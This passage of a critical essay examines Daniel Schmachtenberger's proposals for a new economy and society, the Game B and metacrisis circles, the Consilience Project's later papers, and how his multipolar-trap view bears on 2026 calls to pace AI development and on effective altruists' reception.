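In the first essay, Schmachtenberger required that everyone's incentives match the well-being of everyone else. In 2018 he said this was a mistake, because even a benign reward uses one person's judgement to steer another's choices. He said a mature society would have no structural incentives at all. He expected machines to do the jobs that people now do only for pay, with a basic income as a first step. Yet in 2019 he told Rutt that people in his system would have an incentive to help one another flourish, which sounds like the criterion he had given up.

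### Decisions that benefit everyone

Schmachtenberger calls a choice "omni-win-win" if it benefits everyone it affects. In Civilization Emerging's *New Economics Series 2*, he says people should make such choices whenever they can, and otherwise make the nearest choice that leaves more room for them later. He claims that win-lose conflict comes from perceiving interests as fundamentally separate. That is sometimes true, but two patients who match the same donated kidney are in conflict however they perceive their interests.

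He applied the same idea to politics in the 2018 interview. His example was a proposed bridge that would shorten the drive to work but kill the local owls. A vote would set commuters against people who care about the owls, and the losing side would resent the result. He would instead begin with shared sensemaking, asking everyone affected what matters to them before anyone proposes a solution. They might then find a better site, move the owls or use pontoon boats. If most of the traffic came from one company, moving its headquarters might be simpler.

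This is good advice, and governments already follow some of it. Since 1970, US federal agencies have had to study the environmental effects of major projects and consider alternatives. These studies often improve a project, but they can take years and end in court. A vote at least produces a decision, but Schmachtenberger doesn't say what should happen when every option still harms somebody, or who decides that the discussion has gone on long enough.

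The second essay also claims that designing for everyone's needs at once avoids the intractable calculations that competing interests require. In general it doesn't, because working out whether any design can satisfy a long list of yes-or-no requirements is a standard NP-hard problem. In the 2018 interview, Schmachtenberger rejected utilitarian ethics partly because nobody can predict complex systems well enough to judge actions by their outcomes, but people would need much the same predictions to tell whether a choice benefits everyone. When Rutt said in 2019 that such prediction was effectively impossible, Schmachtenberger answered that people need to become safer holders of power. Rutt then asked how anyone could evaluate a proposed change and what to do about sociopaths, and Schmachtenberger answered only the question about sociopaths.

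Schmachtenberger describes the kind of person who would make good choices. Civilization Emerging's *Advancing Human Sovereignty* defines sovereignty as the product of sentience, intelligence and agency, which roughly mean the capacity to sense and care, to understand, and to act. Because he multiplies them, the weakest has the most influence. Someone who scores 9, 9 and 1 has a sovereignty of 81, while someone who scores 5 on all three has 125. These numbers are only illustrations, since he gives no way to measure any of the three. But a brilliant, driven person with little empathy might score 2 for sentience and 9 for each of the others, which makes 162. That is well above the balanced person's score, although sovereignty is supposed to measure the capacity for good choices.

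### Sociopaths and organs

Rutt had raised the problem of such people, saying that anthropologists find sociopaths in essentially every society, at between half a per cent and 2 per cent of the population, which could mean three million in the United States. Schmachtenberger replied that large hierarchies attract and reward them, since people rise by winning one contest after another. In a small tribe, he said, everyone sees what everyone else does, so people seldom gain by lying and scheming. He wanted to restore that visibility through local groups whose members look after one another and notice when somebody is becoming dangerous.

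Rutt insisted that any design would still have to assume some sociopaths will exist and defend against them, and Schmachtenberger agreed. He compared them to cancer cells, which the body can usually contain because each affects only its neighbours. But a sociopath with powerful technology can affect the whole world, so the local group would have to notice nearly every one in time. People might also dislike that much attention. When Rutt asked how to organise such groups, Schmachtenberger said he knew of no model that would work while private property exists.

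He supported this with another comparison to the body, in which the heart and lungs do not hoard resources from each other and bones store calcium for any part that needs it. But almost all the cells in a body share the same genes and depend on the same body to pass them on, which gives them a common interest that strangers lack. The body is also not omni-win-win, because it kills billions of its own cells every day and, in severe cold, reduces the blood supply to the fingers to keep the core warm, even at the risk of losing them. Nobody would want a society to treat people like that. The comparison shows that very complex cooperation is possible without money, but not that it is possible among people with separate lives and aims.

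### A small society that others copy

Rutt's last doubt was about how to make the transition. He said Game B had stalled because its founders could not see a believable path. Schmachtenberger answered with what he was careful to call a thought experiment, in which a fairly small group builds a complete society where nobody gains by hiding or distorting information. Its members cooperate better than outsiders, so they solve problems that outsiders can't. They export the solutions, which gives other countries a reason not to attack, and freely share the methods behind them. Early adopters join, and others follow once they see the results.

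He told Future Thinkers in 2018 that such a society would need strength, meaning the ability to avoid defeat, rather than power over others. He thought better cooperation was the one advantage rivals could copy without turning it into a weapon, because anyone who adopted it would stop wanting to fight.

That would be true only of someone who adopted all of it. An army or a company could copy the honesty and openness for its own members and become a more dangerous rival to everyone else. The history Schmachtenberger recounts is full of tribes and kingdoms that cooperated among themselves to defeat outsiders. He also pointed out that warlike cultures slaughtered peaceful ones that offered better lives, and it isn't clear that useful exports would have saved them.

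Rutt liked the idea and compared it to a network that becomes more valuable as more people join. But neither could point to a working example. Asked in 2018 whether anyone was building such a society, Schmachtenberger said, in effect, not really. Some intentional communities had better farming or ways to resolve conflict, but they still bought computers from Apple and flew on Boeing aircraft. He had noted earlier in the interview that it took six continents to make his computer, so a small society would have to build a great deal to be complete.

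Schmachtenberger left most of the practical details open, including how many people the society would need, who would pay for it and how it would defend itself if its exports failed to keep the peace. The first New Economics essay promises specifications, measures of success and a plan for carrying them out, but the four published parts contain none of these. The fourth essay on Civilization Emerging says only that the new economy would distribute resources instead of accumulating them and value things in their context instead of by price. At a panel with Forrest Landry and Jordan Greenhall, whose transcript is on Civilization Emerging, he said they did not see themselves as having solutions to the world's problems. In October 2022 the host of The Great Simplification, introducing a fourth conversation with Schmachtenberger, still described a framework for what to do as the eventual goal.

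According to the first essay, the system that bridges the old economy and the new must not make any near-term catastrophe more likely, but ideally it "should simultaneously accelerate the collapse of the current system". This is worrying because the current system feeds some eight billion people and guards the world's nuclear weapons, and Schmachtenberger doesn't explain how anyone could hasten its collapse without risking the catastrophe he wants to prevent.

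## How did the project fit into Game B and the metacrisis circles, and what followed it?

Rutt had reason to ask how a new society could get started, because he had already tried to start one. Game B grew out of conversations in about 2012 and 2013 between Rutt, Jordan Greenhall (who later took the surname Hall) and a small circle of friends. They first considered founding a political party, then decided that elections could not change enough and began to discuss a different social order. By Rutt's account, the group soon split between those who wanted to change themselves first and those who wanted to change institutions first. It also lacked a believable path to a new society, which Rutt was still looking for in 2019.

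The founders call the present order Game A. Rutt later dated it, half-jokingly, to 1694, the year the Bank of England opened. On The Jim Rutt Show in 2021, he credited Game A with giving almost everyone in the West a tolerable life by about 1955. He complains that nobody built in a limit to growth, because people in the 1690s were so few and so poor that the idea would have seemed laughable.

Schmachtenberger was not one of the founders; Hall introduced him to Rutt. He argued that the present society was about to destroy itself, which people can doubt while still wanting a kinder one. He also set a higher standard for whatever came next. He told Rutt in 2019 that the rise of Sumer, the Renaissance and the founding of America had each made some group better at beating outsiders, and that the next change would have to include everyone. By that standard, a community that merely cooperates well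 isn't enough, because it might become a stronger player of Game A. He therefore wanted design criteria before anyone tried to build a new society.

That demand has a drawback, because people who start a community learn from what goes wrong, and a design that nobody builds gives them no failures to learn from. Schmachtenberger himself says that complex systems are too hard to predict, which seems to me a better argument for early experiments than for finishing the design first.

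Sympathisers in these circles greatly admired Schmachtenberger. Cooper coined the word "gobschmacht" for the feeling of astonishment at his eloquence, and praised him for asking people to act, to stop trying to win in a destructive system, and to avoid both cynicism and retreat. The profile quotes no critics. Its one reservation is Cooper's remark that scholars dispute the familiar story that Easter Island's people caused their own collapse. Elsewhere Cooper exaggerates, suggesting that Facebook's part in electing Donald Trump probably raised existential risk "by a few orders of magnitude". Even two orders of magnitude is a factor of 100, so the risk beforehand would have to have been below 1 per cent, and hardly anyone in this milieu believes it was that low.

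### Where the word "metacrisis" came from

Cooper was already using "meta-crisis" for what Schmachtenberger described, though Schmachtenberger himself usually spoke of existential risk and generator functions in those years. Jonah Wilberg traces the word's longer history in *Metacrisis*. In 1970 the Club of Rome, a group concerned with the limits of growth, wrote of a "meta-system of problems" that could not be solved separately. In 2011 Lane and van der Leeuw made a claim close to Schmachtenberger's, that the financial, energy and climate crises shared an origin in the way society organises innovation. They called this a social meta-crisis.

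The word reached his circle by another route. During the 2010s a series of conferences brought together followers of two very broad philosophical systems, Ken Wilber's integral theory and Roy Bhaskar's critical realism. A 2015 anthology from the conferences used "metacrisis" instead of "polycrisis", the existing term for several crises that make one another worse. The editors wanted a word that also covered people's inner lives, including their religion, worldview and sense of meaning. Zak Stein, a philosopher of education who contributed a chapter, later defined the metacrisis as four connected crises of meaning, sensemaking, capability and legitimacy, and wrote that the most pressing problems are "in our heads".

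Stein and Schmachtenberger worked closely together, and Schmachtenberger adopted the word "metacrisis" but shifted the emphasis outwards, to incentives and multipolar traps. Wilberg illustrates the difference with an AI company that adopts a culture of wisdom and caution, and will probably lose its market to a competitor that simply moves fast. Jonathan Rowson, a chess grandmaster who writes on the inner side of the metacrisis, gives a reasonable answer in a 2021 essay. He argues that the communities Elinor Ostrom studied escaped such traps through trust, education and shared beliefs. His essay fills a gap, because Schmachtenberger had not addressed Ostrom's findings.

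The current definition of "metacrisis" covers both the crises and their supposed source. The Consilience Project's *About the Project* applies the word to the world's interconnected problems "and the common underlying dynamics that give rise to them". This helps the theory by putting two claims of very different strength under one name. Interaction between crises is easy to show. In 2022, for example, the war in Ukraine pushed up food prices that the pandemic had already raised. But nobody has shown that the war and the virus came from the same source. Evidence that crises interact supports the idea of a polycrisis, but the idea of a metacrisis also requires evidence of a common cause.

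### From designing a society to informing the public

Stein and Schmachtenberger founded the Consilience Project together with its parent body, the Civilization Research Institute, a US nonprofit. They made their plans in 2020, during the pandemic, and opened the site to the public in 2021. The project was to last five years.

When the site was about a week old, Schmachtenberger explained the change of direction on The Jim Rutt Show. He said the world needs new institutions, but new technology gives a few people so much power that they could impose them on everyone else. For these to come from the public instead, people first have to understand the problems well enough to help design the institutions. He thought schools and the press had become too weak to give people that understanding. In a sense, this was the first step of his old design, which also began with shared sensemaking.

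The project published three kinds of article. Some set out social theory, such as an essay on why democracy depends on a public that can make sense of the issues. Others assessed a current situation, such as China's infrastructure building in East Africa. The third kind, which the project called MetaNews, examined how a polarised story had spread. The first MetaNews article covered rumours during the George Floyd protests of 2020 that somebody was planting pallets of bricks to encourage riots. The left and right blamed each other, and some people blamed the police. The team processed a couple of thousand news articles and found little basis for most of these beliefs, but left several questions open.

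The work is admirable, but Schmachtenberger said they had chosen the easiest case, a story that had lasted about two weeks, because the method took so much labour. Doing the same for climate change or vaccines would be an enormous job, and new rumours would keep appearing in the meantime.

Samo Burja, an analyst on the founding team, hoped the project would be much more than a magazine. In The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of Currents 034*, he described a new school of thought that would help educate citizens for a different kind of civilisation, and said the team would be happy if others copied it. Rutt, an adviser to the project, told listeners he would be gentler than usual, so he challenged the plan less in both launch interviews than he had challenged Schmachtenberger in 2019.

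I think the plan has a problem under Schmachtenberger's own theory, because a multipolar trap doesn't depend on ignorance. The firms on the lake could understand that they were ruining it and still go on dumping. Better public understanding would help only if it led people to accept rules that bind everybody, and he had told Rutt that the existing political system could not enforce such rules. He could answer that an informed public would build a better system. That may be true, but it doesn't answer the original question of what the system is and how it survives among rivals.

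The project publishes its articles without authors' names. It says this is so that readers will judge the content instead of the writer, writers can be frank without fear for their careers, and nobody will chase popularity. Wilberg nevertheless treats the project's longest paper as Schmachtenberger's. The host of The Denizen Podcast's *Redefining Progress* says the paper reflects Schmachtenberger's current thinking, although the guest explaining it is Alex Randall, an editor who helped write it. Anonymity makes it hard to tell how far the later papers give Schmachtenberger's own views. The Institute takes responsibility for them, and he is listed first on the team, in charge of strategy.

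The project no longer publishes regularly. Randall says that it quickly found a large audience, which brought the Institute other work, and that the small team then had less time for articles.

None of this was a formal succession from Civilization Emerging. The older site stayed online, and work on social design continued elsewhere. *Program areas at Civilization Research Institute*, an entry in the American nonprofit database Cause IQ, lists the Consilience Project as one programme and catastrophic risk and social systems design as another. The latter includes experiments with alternative forms of governance, but some of its papers circulate only privately, so outsiders can't tell whether anyone has filled in the missing parts of the blueprint.

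### What the later papers kept and changed

In the early talks, technology mostly multiplied the harm that rivalry was already doing. In the later work, it also changes what people value, a point the Consilience Project makes in the title of one of its main articles, *Technology is Not Values Neutral*. Schmachtenberger's example is the plough, which changes how people see animals as well as how much they can grow. Hunters who believe in the spirit of the buffalo can kill one and still honour it, but a farmer who needs an animal to pull a plough has to castrate it and whip it all day, and will find the old belief hard to keep.

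*Development in Progress* (2024) applies this suspicion to the idea of progress. It begins with Thomas Midgley, a chemist at General Motors who in 1921 stopped engines from knocking by adding lead to petrol. The lead poisoned people all over the world, and the last country to ban it for cars did so in 2021. The Consilience Project calls this kind of progress "immature" because it is judged by its intended benefit, without regard to side effects. The project argues that a change should count as progress only if its makers have identified the side effects and dealt with them "as far as reasonably possible".

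Those last words are a concession, and so is the paper's admission that difficult trade-offs will remain. The New Economics essays had called for choices that benefit everyone, whereas this paper calls for weighing everyone's interests seriously, which a government or a company could attempt. This also brings the project closer to Rutt, whose carbon tax was meant to make polluters count the side effects of what they do. The two approaches differ mainly in timing, as the paper proposes that designers deal with the harm in advance.

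The paper is less convincing when it plays down past progress. It responds to the rise in life expectancy by saying that many measures of the quality of life are getting worse. Loneliness and anxiety matter, but much of the rise came from fewer children dying, and a lonely adulthood is still much better than death at three. In 1800 more than two in five children died before the age of five, and today fewer than one in 25 do. The paper's main example, artificial fertiliser, pollutes rivers and seas but also grows the food for roughly half the people alive.

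The Civilization Research Institute's *Reality Check* (2025) goes much further. It finds no historical precedent for a strategy equal to today's dangers, and says that the best current practices in business, law, politics, education and other fields are "themselves primary causes of the metacrisis". Its evidence is a long series of graphs showing that, after sixty years of environmental campaigning, the world uses more pesticide, makes more plastic and burns more fossil fuel than before.

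But a rising graph doesn't show that a policy failed. If pollution would have gone from 100 to 200 without a law and went to 150 with it, pollution still rose, but the law prevented a quarter of what there would have been. To call an effort useless, or harmful on balance, one has to estimate what would have happened otherwise, and the document mostly compares the present with the past. The starting point matters too. The document says the world's nuclear arsenal is thousands of times deadlier than at the beginning of the Cold War, when there were only a handful of bombs. Since 1986, the number of warheads has fallen from about 70,000 to about 12,000. The document says the rivals worked on better missiles instead, which is partly true, but I would still prefer 12,000 warheads to 70,000.

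Some of its claims are too strong. For example, it says that building a renewable energy plant can take as much energy as the plant produces in decades, but the usual estimates are one to three years of output for solar panels and about a year or less for wind turbines.

The eradication of smallpox is a better test of whether there are precedents. The Soviet Union proposed the campaign in 1958, the United States became a major backer despite their rivalry, and one of the deadliest diseases in history was gone by 1980. Yet the Soviet Union was also secretly developing smallpox as a weapon, and the end of routine vaccination left later generations without protection. This makes the campaign a strong example of Schmachtenberger's point that a solution can create a new danger. But it still saved many millions of lives and was clearly not a net harm.

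*Reality Check* includes educational efforts and media campaigns among the approaches that have fallen short, and the Consilience Project has elements of both. The Institute says it is now developing methods for designing better solutions, which is a step before the specifications that the first New Economics essay had promised.

### AI moves towards the centre

AI was one danger among many in the early talks. In 2019 Schmachtenberger listed artificial general intelligence (a machine able to do most of what people can) for Rutt alongside climate change, the loss of species and a third world war. In May 2023, a few months after the release of ChatGPT, he discussed AI for three and a half hours with Nate Hagens, the host of The Great Simplification, in the podcast episode *Artificial Intelligence and the Superorganism*.

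His argument there extends his older complaint, that people's power outgrows their judgement, to organisations with narrow goals. An agency whose budget depends on how many hungry people it feeds will use fertiliser that kills life in the sea, since nobody pays it to protect the sea. AI makes people better at achieving almost any goal, so it makes every narrow goal more dangerous, even if no machine turns against its makers. He was also struck that companies had built products on the new language models within months. A technology is very hard to withdraw once others depend on it.

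He then argued that abstaining from a technology would not work, because multipolar traps make it obligatory once it gives its users an edge. In his example, the people who would not whip an ox grew less food and had fewer children than their neighbours. He called it naive to reject technology on principle, since those who do so give up their influence over the future. In 2019 he had told Rutt more bluntly that nobody can stop exponential technology.

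The events of 2026 are a partial test of this. In July, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for a slowdown in September, and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind backed him, as Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei outlined a law that would let the government block risky training and might make developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

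By early December none of these proposals was binding. Six countries and ten companies had signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security in November, but The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (November 2026) noted that the call set no deadlines and no common limits on risk, and neither the United States nor China signed. The European Union's AI Act has legal force, and since August 2025 it has required developers of the most capable new models to assess and reduce severe risks, but it doesn't limit the pace of development.

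So far this is what one would expect from a multipolar trap, since a firm on the lake could sensibly keep dumping while asking for a ban that bound everyone. The calls support Schmachtenberger's claim that the racers won't stop alone. But they cast some doubt on his stronger claim that nobody can stop the race, because the leading racers have asked governments to help slow it, which fossil fuel companies seldom did. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", and a rule that suits the leaders may well be a bad one. If a binding agreement follows and holds, Schmachtenberger will have been too pessimistic.

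### What effective altruists made of it

Effective altruists, who try to find the most useful ways of doing good, mostly ignored the idea of the metacrisis, even though many of them work on existential risk. When one of them asked why, a sceptic replied that it seemed to be a collection of familiar ideas about failures of cooperation. The sceptic wanted a specific problem with a solution, good evidence for the solution, and a way to tell whether it was working. For the sceptic, approval voting, which lets people vote for as many candidates as they like, met that standard, unlike asking what we really mean by money. A defender replied that people who insist on pairing problems with solutions this neatly end up rearranging the deckchairs on the Titanic, and suggested work on trust, which the defender said would help with nuclear weapons, climate change and AI at once. But when asked what effective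 altruists should do that they weren't already doing, the defender mainly wanted them to rank existing causes differently.

Wilberg has made the most careful attempt to win this audience over. Wilberg (2025) picked out five ideas in a September talk, *Metacrisis and AI governance*. A longer written version, *Metacrisis as a framework for AI governance*, appeared on LessWrong, a forum popular with AI safety researchers. Three of the five ideas are that there are many catastrophic threats, that they have structural roots and that AI is prominent among them. As Wilberg says, AI governance researchers largely accept these three already, which makes them good common ground but poor reasons to read Schmachtenberger.

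The fourth idea is that civilisation is misaligned with human values, much as an AI system might be. Someone replying to the announcement of the talk asked whether civilisation is a single system with clear boundaries, and whether there has ever been a properly aligned one to compare it with. Wilberg accepted the first point and switched to "global system" in places, but the second is harder to answer.

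The fifth idea, the "third attractor", is the most useful. An attractor is a state that a system tends to move towards, and Schmachtenberger now thinks the world is being drawn towards two bad ones, uncoordinated catastrophe and authoritarian control. He wants a third that avoids both. Wilberg infers that people who work on AI should worry about oppressive control as much as about failures of coordination. That is good advice for anyone designing a worldwide limit on AI, because somebody would have to enforce it. Treating authoritarian control as an attractor is also a change from 2019, when Schmachtenberger expected a surveillance state to fail because it would innovate too slowly. If he was right, the world might pass through such a regime but would not settle there.

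Feedback can't be the only test, though the sceptic's demand for it is fair when someone proposes a new voting system. Nobody gets feedback on whether they have prevented a disaster that has never happened, and effective altruists support a good deal of work to prevent such disasters. They can usually ask for a specific intervention and an explanation of how it would lower the risk, and here they had good reason to be disappointed.
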